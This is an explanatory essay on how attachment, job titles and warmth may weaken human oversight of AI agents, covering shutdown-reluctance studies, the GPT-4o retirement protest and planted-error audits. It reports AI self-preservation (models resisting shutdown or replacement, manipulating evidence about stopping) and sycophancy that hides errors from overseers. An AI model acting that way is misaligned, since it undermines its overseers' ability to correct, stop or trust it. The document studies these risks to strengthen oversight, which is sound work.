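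How an agent is presented doesn't determine how its overseer sees it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphic design, such as giving a system a name or a voice, from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret the system. The operator of the booking-software business could call her agent by name and still regard it as a program. Freire and colleagues also separate crediting a system with agency, such as planning and self-control, from crediting it with experience, such as pain or pleasure. Someone who believes an agent plans well may see less need to check it, while someone who believes it can be hurt may find saying no to it harder.

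### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check a document differently when they believe an "AI employee" wrote it. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

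About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
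- ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart
- Alex, a human employee with the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *R* with precision *P*, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors:

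F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Unlike the detection rate alone, the F1 score penalises a manager who flags everything.

Across all the managers, the AI employee label made no detectable difference to any main outcome. Managers in the AI tool group caught 41% of the errors, and the AI employee group caught 0.3 percentage points fewer. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about four points fewer to four points more. A name, a job title and six months on the team therefore had little effect on the average manager's checking, at least in a 20-minute exercise.

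### Managers whose firms put AI on the chart

The results looked different among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows the AI tool group's results and the change when managers believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts.

| Outcome | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers with AI on the chart, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
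|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The F1 score fell by about 16% of its starting value, and requests for further review rose by 44%. Managers who asked for further review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Almost everyone asked when there was no penalty for doing so.

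Managers in this subgroup did not do worse when they believed a human employee had written the drafts, so the drop doesn't seem to be a general effect of supervising someone else's work.

Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), a Fortune article, reported the lower error detection as if it applied to everyone in the AI employee group. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, also gives a drop of 18% without mentioning the subgroup. The summary also reports that responsibility for errors shifted nine points away from individuals and eight points towards the AI. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, shifts of that size occur only among managers with AI on the chart, so the 18% almost certainly describes that subgroup too.

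The exact percentage depends on the version and the measure. The 16% in the draft is the drop in the F1 score, while the detection rate fell by 19%. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* still gives about 16% for the version published in July, and Heil's *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a newsletter article named after the paper, gives 17% for a later one. These differences matter much less than whether the drop applies to all the managers or to fewer than a quarter of them.

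### How much the subgroup result can bear

If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, that is about 187 managers, or roughly 62 for each account of who wrote the drafts. The accuracy results cover only 713 managers, so the groups behind them were even smaller. The label's effect on the F1 score differed between the two kinds of organisation by 0.084, with a 95% margin of about 0.076 either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

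Researchers who divide a sample several ways will sometimes find a difference by chance. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits showed the same pattern. If the label had no effect on anyone, four independent splits would have a 19% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The experiment's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the outcomes in advance but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. According to Heil, the organisation chart split was not the researchers' main planned split.

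There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Wiles and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the split, that people take a label like "AI employee" more seriously where the organisation itself does. Error detection, requests for review and responsibility all moved in the direction this explanation predicts, but all three measures came from the same managers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

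Even if the effect is real, the organisation chart may not have caused it. Organisations with AI on the chart were more often very large, and their managers in the survey were less senior. These managers were also more likely to say that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, compared with 59% elsewhere). But in the experiment, those in the AI tool group caught 37% of the errors, compared with 42% for managers at other organisations.

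The wording also makes it harder to attribute the difference to attachment, because the AI tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might have checked ALEX-3 less because being kept on for six months suggests a decent track record. A third condition, with an unnamed tool that the manager had used for six months, would help separate the effect of the name and job title from that of the implied experience.

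### Less responsible, not more trusting

The managers in the subgroup who caught fewer of ALEX-3's errors were no more confident about signing off the documents, and they asked for more help, so trust doesn't seem to explain why they missed more. Wiles told HCAMag that managers didn't necessarily think the AI's work was good, but felt that "it's already not my job". She said that if people named a spreadsheet Steve, they might start to believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager the team interviewed had an AI agent called Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

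The effect doesn't look like attachment either. The managers knew ALEX-3 only from a paragraph of text, and they weren't asked whether they would miss it. Across the full sample, managers became more willing to coach the author when they believed the author was a human employee, but not when they believed it was an AI employee. So giving the software a job title did not make managers treat it quite like a junior colleague.

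According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), simply pairing an employee with AI can make the employee seem more responsible for a bad outcome. Customers and managers might therefore hold an overseer more responsible for an agent's errors, even if she feels less responsible for them herself.

Asking for more review could also be sensible. In organisations with AI on the organisation chart, managers who believed ALEX-3 wrote the drafts made the right choice about requesting further review about 17 percentage points more often, judged by whether they had caught fewer than half of the errors. A second reviewer might make up for the weaker first check. If the second reviewer caught 37% of the remaining errors, whoever asked for help, the subgroup's figures imply that the two reviews together would catch about 49% of the errors with either label. The second reviewer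 would have more work, but no more errors would get through. The experiment didn't include a second review, so this is only a possibility.

The booking-software operator has no colleague to ask, so if she felt less responsible for her agent's work and her detection rate fell by the same seven points, nothing would offset the loss.

### A friendly assistant and a flood barrier

Warmth is closer to attachment than a job title is. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth in a single session with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks and recommended setting money aside for them, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI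 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers varied how it presented them in two ways. A warm assistant praised the participant's questions and used emojis, while a neutral one did neither. A contextualised assistant explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might get a nursing analogy. Each participant used an assistant with one of the four combinations.

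The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in confidence in the experts, and reliance as a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it. After the second decision, participants also rated their emotional trust in the assistant and their trust in its competence.

The plain assistant, which was neutral and used no personal analogies, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and personal analogies alone each made the fall in confidence about seven points smaller. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Participants clearly noticed both features, but neither changed their trust significantly or their reliance detectably. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

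These results are evidence against the idea that friendliness generally lowers people's guard. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent. They cite earlier research in which people who wanted to be accurate were persuaded more by such sources than by warm sources that seemed incompetent. An overseer trying to catch errors also wants to be accurate, so a terse, precise agent might mislead her more easily than one that praises her questions.

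The experiment has limits as a test of scrutiny. The flood barrier decision had no correct answer, so participants who sided with the assistant had not necessarily missed an error, and the reliance measure in the trial by Kirk and colleagues has a similar weakness. The neutral assistant already scored above the midpoint for warmth, which left less room for a difference between the assistants. Most participants also finished the study in about 15 minutes, with nothing of their own at stake.

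Earlier work cited by Yazan and colleagues also found that warmth led people to accept AI answers mainly when they were uncertain. Overseers are often uncertain, for example when a code change is too technical for them to follow. If warmth affects scrutiny, it may have the most effect in those cases.

### Why a warm agent might err more and be caught less

Warmth can also make the AI's work worse. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training language models to display even superficial warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that steering models towards warmth raised sycophancy.

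One possible reason is that correcting people is often unpleasant. If training favours replies that feel kind, a model may learn to soften corrections or leave them out. This may not affect every task. A warm agent might add up an invoice as accurately as a cold one but be less likely to object when the operator is about to pay it twice.

Agreeing with users may earn an agent trust that friendly phrases alone don't. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalisation increased trust when an assistant shared its users' opinions. Their own assistant never agreed with participants, which they think may be why its personal analogies failed to raise trust. Agreement also may not make an agent seem less helpful. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated warm and cold models almost equally helpful despite the difference in sycophancy.

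If a warmer agent makes more errors and its operator also catches a smaller share of them, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 requests and the operator catches 80% of them, so four reach customers. If a warmer version made 30 errors and the operator caught 70%, nine would reach customers, more than twice as many. These figures are invented, and no experiment has measured both changes together.

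Sycophancy could also lower her detection rate without making her less careful. Say she wrongly believes that a customer's contract allows a price increase, and asks the agent to write the letter. A sycophantic agent writes it without telling her about the clause that forbids the increase. She can read every word and still approve it, because the error matches her own belief. To catch the error, she would have to check the contract, which she has no particular reason to do.

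### Attachment and error detection have not been measured together

No published study appears to have followed the same people over months and measured both their attachment to an AI agent and how well they detect its errors. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

| Study | What it varied | Measured attachment? | Counted missed errors or dangers? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Name, job title and time on the team | No | Yes | 20 minutes |
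| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth and personal analogies | No, only trust | No | One session |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Yes | No | Up to four weeks |
| Anthropic's coding study | When a dangerous command appeared | No | Yes | One session |

Together, these studies make it unlikely that a name and job title alone cause a large, immediate drop in most people's scrutiny. Scrutiny may still drop moderately in workplaces that treat agents as staff, probably because people feel less responsible there. The studies also show that friendly wording in a single conversation doesn't reliably make an AI system more persuasive.

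This evidence can't show whether a bond that has grown over months makes an overseer check less, or even whether *b*, the effect of attachment on detection in the simple model, is positive. Nobody has measured how much detection falls with each point of separation distress. It would have to fall by about 1.7 percentage points for the six-point difference in distress between Kirk and colleagues' warm and cold models to lower an operator's detection rate by ten percentage points.

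Attachment might also have the opposite effect from a job title. The managers in the subgroup seem to have handed responsibility to ALEX-3, but an operator who has spent months correcting her agent's notes may feel more responsible for what it does, as a teacher might for a pupil. That would give her a reason to check its work more carefully, although she might also want to believe that it had learned from her corrections.

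### When familiarity helps an overseer

Familiarity also gives an overseer something to compare the agent's behaviour with. After six months, the operator knows how her agent usually writes to customers, when it pays bills and which requests it marks as urgent. If it suddenly sends a curt letter or asks to pay a supplier on a Sunday night, she may notice at once. A new overseer, even one with better technical skills, would see nothing unusual. The same knowledge might help her notice that an update has changed the agent, even if nobody told her.

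This advantage applies to errors that look unusual. Suppose the agent makes 50 errors, 20 that look unusual and 30 that look like its normal work. A newcomer who catches half of each kind finds 25. The experienced operator might catch 80% of the unusual errors but only 30% of the ordinary-looking ones, because she has stopped closely reading work that looks normal. She would also find 25, but she would miss 21 of the ordinary-looking errors, while the newcomer would miss 15.

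Whether that trade is good depends on which errors do more harm. An agent that has gone badly wrong may behave strangely in ways that only an overseer who knows it well would recognise. But if an agent has misread a rule from the beginning, it will apply the rule the same way every time, and its overseer will come to regard the mistake as normal.

There is little direct evidence that familiarity helps. Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. People who used chatbots more often trusted the assistant more. So general familiarity with AI didn't make people harder to sway, though knowing one agent's habits is a different kind of familiarity.

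An agent's manner can also stay the same when its work goes wrong. If it takes a fraudulent account number from a tampered invoice, it may still ask for approval in its usual words, so knowing its habits would not warn the operator.

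## Reluctance to correct, reset or replace an agent one is attached to

An overseer who finds an error still has to act on it. She can refuse the agent's plan, wipe its memory, revert it to an earlier version or switch it off. Some of these may feel unkind, and if she thinks of the agent as a companion, resetting it or switching it off may even feel like harming it.

### Why attachment may matter more here

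Attachment includes a wish to keep the agent, so it can directly influence a decision to shut the agent down. It can affect error detection only indirectly, by making the overseer less inclined to check the agent's work or doubt it. An overseer may also spend an evening deciding whether to wipe six months of notes, which gives her feelings more time to influence her than a five-second approval does. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose mainly when people were about to lose the model, so an overseer may feel it most when she has to decide whether to keep the agent.

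*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions, found that people's reactions to losing a companion depended partly on whether they saw the loss as final. An overseer may therefore find it easier to suspend an agent than to delete it if she expects the same agent to return.

### Robots that object to being switched off

Researchers have studied this reluctance with robots since at least 2007. In an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, described in IEEE Spectrum, people played a game with a robot for about eight minutes. They were then told to switch it off and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality, and the robot begged them not to. Everyone switched it off, but they hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither.

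In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are less willing to switch off a robot that objects. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, which an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. With some participants the robot joked and talked about its birthday, and with others it kept strictly to the task. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of the sessions, the robot responded with "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid of the dark.

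Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Others gave less emotional reasons, such as curiosity or having been given the choice.

The robot's sociable manner had no detectable effect on whether people left it on. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but liking it didn't make them hesitate longer. They hesitated longest when the strictly task-focused robot objected, taking 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when the sociable one objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the task-focused robot's objection clashed with people's impression of it as a machine and left them searching for an explanation.

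This result counts somewhat against attachment as the cause, since the robot's plea affected people's decisions but how much they liked the robot did not. However, ten minutes is too short to form much of a bond, and leaving the robot on did no harm.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told participants in advance to switch Nao off when they finished, which made the choice more like an overseer's. When participants were about to do so, the robot asked them not to. Of the 106 participants, 35 didn't switch it off at that point. That number includes people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, and apparently everyone switched the robot off in the end. No group had a silent robot, so the study can't show how many people held back because of the plea.

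Some participants had supervised the robot during the task, while others had worked with it as equals or only talked to it. Ten of the 35 supervisors left it on, as did 13 of the 38 equals and 12 of the 33 who only talked to it. These differences could easily be due to chance. Among those who switched it off, supervisors decided faster. People who felt more tension at the request were more likely to leave the robot on, which suggests that some did so because they were unsettled rather than fond of it.

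Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, studied the scenario closest to resetting a persistent agent. They asked 519 people to imagine that the maker of their home robot had found a defect that might endanger the household and wanted them to reset the robot, which would erase its memories. In the scenario, the robot appealed to their shared history and pleaded with them not to. People who tended to attribute minds to animals, machines and nature were less willing to reset it. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about resetting it but were no less willing to do so.

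The published sums of squares imply an average willingness to reset the robot of about 8.3 on a 0–10 scale, so most people expected to go through with it. But they were only imagining the robot and their history with it.

### What a language model could add

No one seems to have repeated the switch-off experiment with people deciding whether to shut down a language model they have used for months. Recent robot research shows that the manner of a shutdown can change how people interpret it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robotic arm that seemed to watch them, and then switched it off. When all its motors cut out at once, most students described the arm as dying. When it first folded slowly inward, most said it had gone to sleep. Software that presents a suspension as a pause might similarly make overseers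 less reluctant to suspend an agent.

A language model can also object more persuasively than a robot with one scripted line. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites reports of companion apps that respond to a user's plan to leave by describing themselves as hurt or afraid, which can worsen the guilt some users already feel about deleting them. A work agent might raise practical objections instead. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for models that resist replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. Such objections are hard to judge because they can be true, and a good adviser would mention the real risks of replacing an agent. The overseer can estimate the risks and losses from her own records instead of guessing at the agent's motives.

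She also cannot assume that an agent will accept a shutdown just because its instructions require it to. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

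The largest real-world case of people resisting a model's replacement involved GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed access for most users. Within hours, people posted petitions and messages of grief under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying users within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth. In response, the company had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*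 that some of those who remained tried to build their own versions. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT soon after, on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment. One user, who had named the AI Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". About 13% (192 posts) described depending on the model for work, and 93 of those also expressed attachment.

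Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag through March 2026 and used a language model to classify 61,846 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together, and most of those also cited the relationship.

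These percentages describe people who joined a protest, and some posted many times. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Attachment also wasn't the protesters' only motive. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights, but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. An overseer who chooses to replace her agent wouldn't have that grievance.

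Still, the case shows that users may fight to keep a model that its maker considers less safe in some respects. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This wouldn't require any intent from the model, since users who find it comforting may defend it unprompted.

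### Three reasons for keeping an agent

An overseer might want to keep her agent because she is fond of it, because she worries about its welfare, or because replacing it would mean losing months of stored context. She can tell these reasons apart by imagining that an unfamiliar agent received a perfect copy of the old one's notes and worked just as well. If that would satisfy her, her reason is practical. If she would miss the old agent, her reason is affection. If she would worry about what happened to the old agent even without missing it, her reason is concern for its welfare.

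Affection is a legitimate reason for an overseer to keep an agent that works well, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe to run. If she delays stopping a faulty agent, her customers may be harmed too. Since she may not notice that affection is influencing her, she has reason to set stopping rules in advance and make suspension easy to reverse.

An overseer could be concerned for the agent's welfare on moral grounds without being fond of it. The basic argument is that if an AI system might have experiences or interests, deleting it might wrong it, and even a small chance of that can justify precautions that take little effort. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists potential risks to models' welfare among the downsides of retiring them, along with the loss to users who value particular models. The company has committed to preserving model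 weights (the numbers that training produces and that define a model) and to interviewing models about their retirement. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations*. Preserving the weights could therefore benefit both attached users and, if models have interests, the models themselves.

Sceptics can reply that an agent's pleas are poor evidence of an inner life. Nao's fear of the dark was scripted, and Kirk and colleagues could strengthen or weaken a model's claims to have feelings by changing one number. This is a good reason to discount what an agent says about itself, but it doesn't show that the agent has no interests. Any interests might belong to the model, in which case replacing it matters most, or depend on the accumulated notes, in which case wiping the memory could be worse.

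Suspending the agent preserves both the model and its notes, and the agent already sits idle between sessions. Someone who takes its welfare seriously can therefore still suspend it, but should be much more hesitant to delete it permanently. Even strong interests wouldn't give the agent a right to keep running while it endangers others, just as people restrain dogs that bite although few doubt that dogs can suffer.

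The practical cost is the easiest to estimate. The booking-software operator has spent nearly 22 hours correcting her agent's notes, worth about $1,300 at the $60 an hour used for her reviews. She can't get those hours back either way, so she should consider how long it would take to rebuild the notes. If she saves a copy every week, reverting to the last one would lose at most about 50 minutes of corrections. Backups thus reduce the work she would have to redo after stopping the agent, though they don't make up for the work it would have done in the meantime.

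### An unexplained payment

One Monday, the operator finds that $1,900 went to a company she doesn't recognise. She doesn't remember approving the payment, but she gets 200 requests a day and may have forgotten. She can suspend the agent for a week while she investigates, or let it keep working and ask it for an explanation.

The agent saves her four hours a day, so a week without it costs her about $1,200. Suppose a serious fault would lose her $50,000 if the agent kept running that week, and that suspending it would prevent the whole loss. Suspending it is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1,200/50,000, or 2.4%, and she puts that chance at 10%.

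Asking costs almost nothing, but the answer may not tell her much. Say a sound agent would give a convincing explanation 95% of the time and a faulty one 60% of the time, perhaps by repeating what a forged invoice said. After a convincing explanation, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

which is still well above 2.4%. *The Law of Stop* raises the more general problem that an AI system can manipulate the evidence on which people decide whether to stop it.

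She would learn more by checking her bank records and calling the company on a number she finds herself. If a sound agent would pass these checks 95% of the time and a faulty one only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.6%, and she can switch the agent back on. If the checks take a day, as they might, the suspension costs her $240 instead of $1,200. She should therefore suspend the agent before questioning it, which she can do during that day with its access to money, mail and code turned off.

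Attachment could change this decision in two ways. She might knowingly accept the risk to avoid a week without the agent, but at a 10% chance of a fault, she would have to value its company that week at more than $3,800. More plausibly, she might find its explanation too convincing. If she believed that a faulty agent could explain itself well only 10% of the time, the same explanation would lower her estimate of the chance of a fault to about 1.2%, and she would leave the agent running, thinking she was following the evidence. Trust built on a good track record could mislead her in the same way, so this mistake alone wouldn't show that she was attached.

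If she finds that the agent saved a forged account number, she can restore its notes from before the forgery and switch the agent back on. She should keep the corrupted notes where the agent can't read them, because they may show which other payments used the same number.

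## How to measure whether scrutiny has fallen, and why

The operator of the booking-software business can infer from an unexplained payment that she approved at least one bad request, but not whether she misses more errors than she did six months ago. The easiest place to check is the approval log, which records each request, her answer and how long she took.

### What an approval log can show

Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing review time with the complexity of the agent's work. If an operator used to spend 20 seconds on a one-line code change and four minutes on a 300-line one, and now spends 15 seconds on each, she has probably stopped reading the long ones.

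Some evidence suggests that time spent on a task is a useful sign of scrutiny. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants caught the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code.

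Self-rated confidence and keyboard activity were less useful signs. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Those who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading. An employer who treats keyboard activity as attention could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

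Review time can fall without a loss of scrutiny, since the operator may know the code better by now or the agent may present its work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

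An overseer may refuse an agent less often only because the agent has improved. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the British data regulator's advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. It makes sense to require both conditions, because a reviewer who routinely agrees with a reliable system may be right to do so.

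Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as a reviewer of short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. But fewer requests don't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because an operator may ask for less evidence once her agent attaches the bank statement without being asked.

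Time of day can help identify fatigue. If the operator approves requests much faster after four in the afternoon, she may be tired, or the agent may send its routine requests late in the day. If the mix of requests is the same all day, a decline in scrutiny that disappears every morning points to fatigue, since fondness for the agent shouldn't vanish overnight.

Even if all these signs change together, the log doesn't show how many errors she approved. Estimating that takes planted errors.

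### How to plant an error

The idea is older than airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea's basic principles to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The tester starts by choosing realistic mistakes, ideally based on ones the agent has made. *Counting the Bandages* used figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with two digits swapped. For the operator, similar mistakes would be last year's price in a renewal letter, a refund to a customer with nearly the same name, or an invoice with a new account number. The tester should write a large set in advance and assign them to months at random, because otherwise a harder batch in month four could look like a decline in scrutiny.

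The next step is to hide the planted errors among real requests. Each error needs the same layout, wording and timing as the agent's ordinary requests, and should appear at unpredictable moments. The operator should agree to the tests in advance but not know when they will happen.

*Blocking execution* prevents harm when the operator fails to catch a planted request. The software gives the request a mark that neither she nor the agent can see, and if she approves the request, the software stops the payment before any money moves. The tester should try out the block first, because if it fails, the test will send money to the wrong account.

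For *scoring*, the tester should ask the operator for a short reason with each refusal. If she refuses the invoice because its date looks odd and never notices the account number, she hasn't caught the planted error. The tester should also record how many sound requests she refuses.

*Telling the overseer afterwards* lets her learn from the test and keeps false information out of her records. If the tester altered a genuine invoice, the correct version must go back into the queue for a fresh decision. Telling her at once gives her the most useful feedback but also makes her more alert. Waiting until the end of the month gives a cleaner measurement, but for weeks she may remember a fake supplier account number as real.

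### What airports have learned from false threats

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. In a method called threat image projection, their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether the threat was an inserted image. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

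*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added them to 2.9% of bags. The paper compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

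Screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the false ones. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing people or months than for estimating how many real errors get through. An operator who catches 90% of planted errors may catch a much smaller share of the agent's own errors.

The average score at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. An operator who repeatedly sees the same planted mistakes might likewise keep a steady score while she checks everything else less carefully.

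Some false threats also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. By their ratings, 34% of such images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 screeners, estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if no false threat sat at an odd angle to the objects around it.

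Planted targets can also improve performance. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for rare letters on a screen, and their detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added extra targets and gave feedback on them. In another experiment, people searched for two letters, but the extra targets were always the same letter, and people got better at finding only that one. Planting only false invoices might therefore make the operator better at checking invoices without helping her spot bad code.

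More catches don't always mean better judgement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added many known targets to a simulated search for tumours. In their more realistic experiment, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms than under a system in which two people read each image. The researchers measured how well people told targets from harmless images with

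*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the rate of false alarms and *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. By this measure, the participants were about equally good under both systems. They had become more willing to report a target. Earlier studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who check cell samples did find an improvement in *d*′ after a burst of frequent targets, so the evidence is mixed.

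The same formula helps to interpret a decline. Suppose the operator once caught 90% of planted errors and refused 10% of sound requests, and now catches 55% and refuses 0.7%. Her *d*′ is about 2.6 in both periods. She can tell good requests from bad ones as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence before she refuses. If she caught 55% and still refused 10% of sound requests, her *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.4, meaning she had become worse at telling them apart.

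### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the operator misses 2 of 20 planted errors in month one and 9 of 20 in month four. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide those 11 misses between two groups of 20 at least this unevenly. Here it is about 3% (two-sided *p* = 0.03), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

Suppose she gets only five planted errors a month and catches all five in month one and three in month four. Her detection rate has dropped by 40 percentage points, more than the 35-point drop in the larger test. But she missed only two errors, and if the misses fell at random, both would land in the same month four times out of nine (*p* = 0.44). With five errors a month, she would have to catch at least four fewer for the drop to be significant at the usual 5% level. So a small test that finds no significant change doesn't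 show that her scrutiny has held up.

Even 20 errors a month can be too few to reveal a real decline. If her true detection rate fell from 90% to 55%, a test of that size would reach significance only about 62% of the time. The table shows roughly how many errors she would need for an 80% chance.

| True fall in detection rate | Planted errors needed in each month | Share of her monthly requests |
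|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 55% | 30 | 0.7% |
| From 80% to 60% | 90 | 2% |
| From 80% to 70% | 310 | 7% |

Thirty planted errors a month, at two minutes each, take an hour, which is manageable. Three hundred and ten would take more than ten hours, and the overseer would spend much of her attention on invented mistakes. For one person, planted errors can reveal a sharp drop in scrutiny but not a gradual decline, unless she pools several months. She should also decide in advance which months to compare, since testing every pair will eventually produce a significant difference by chance.

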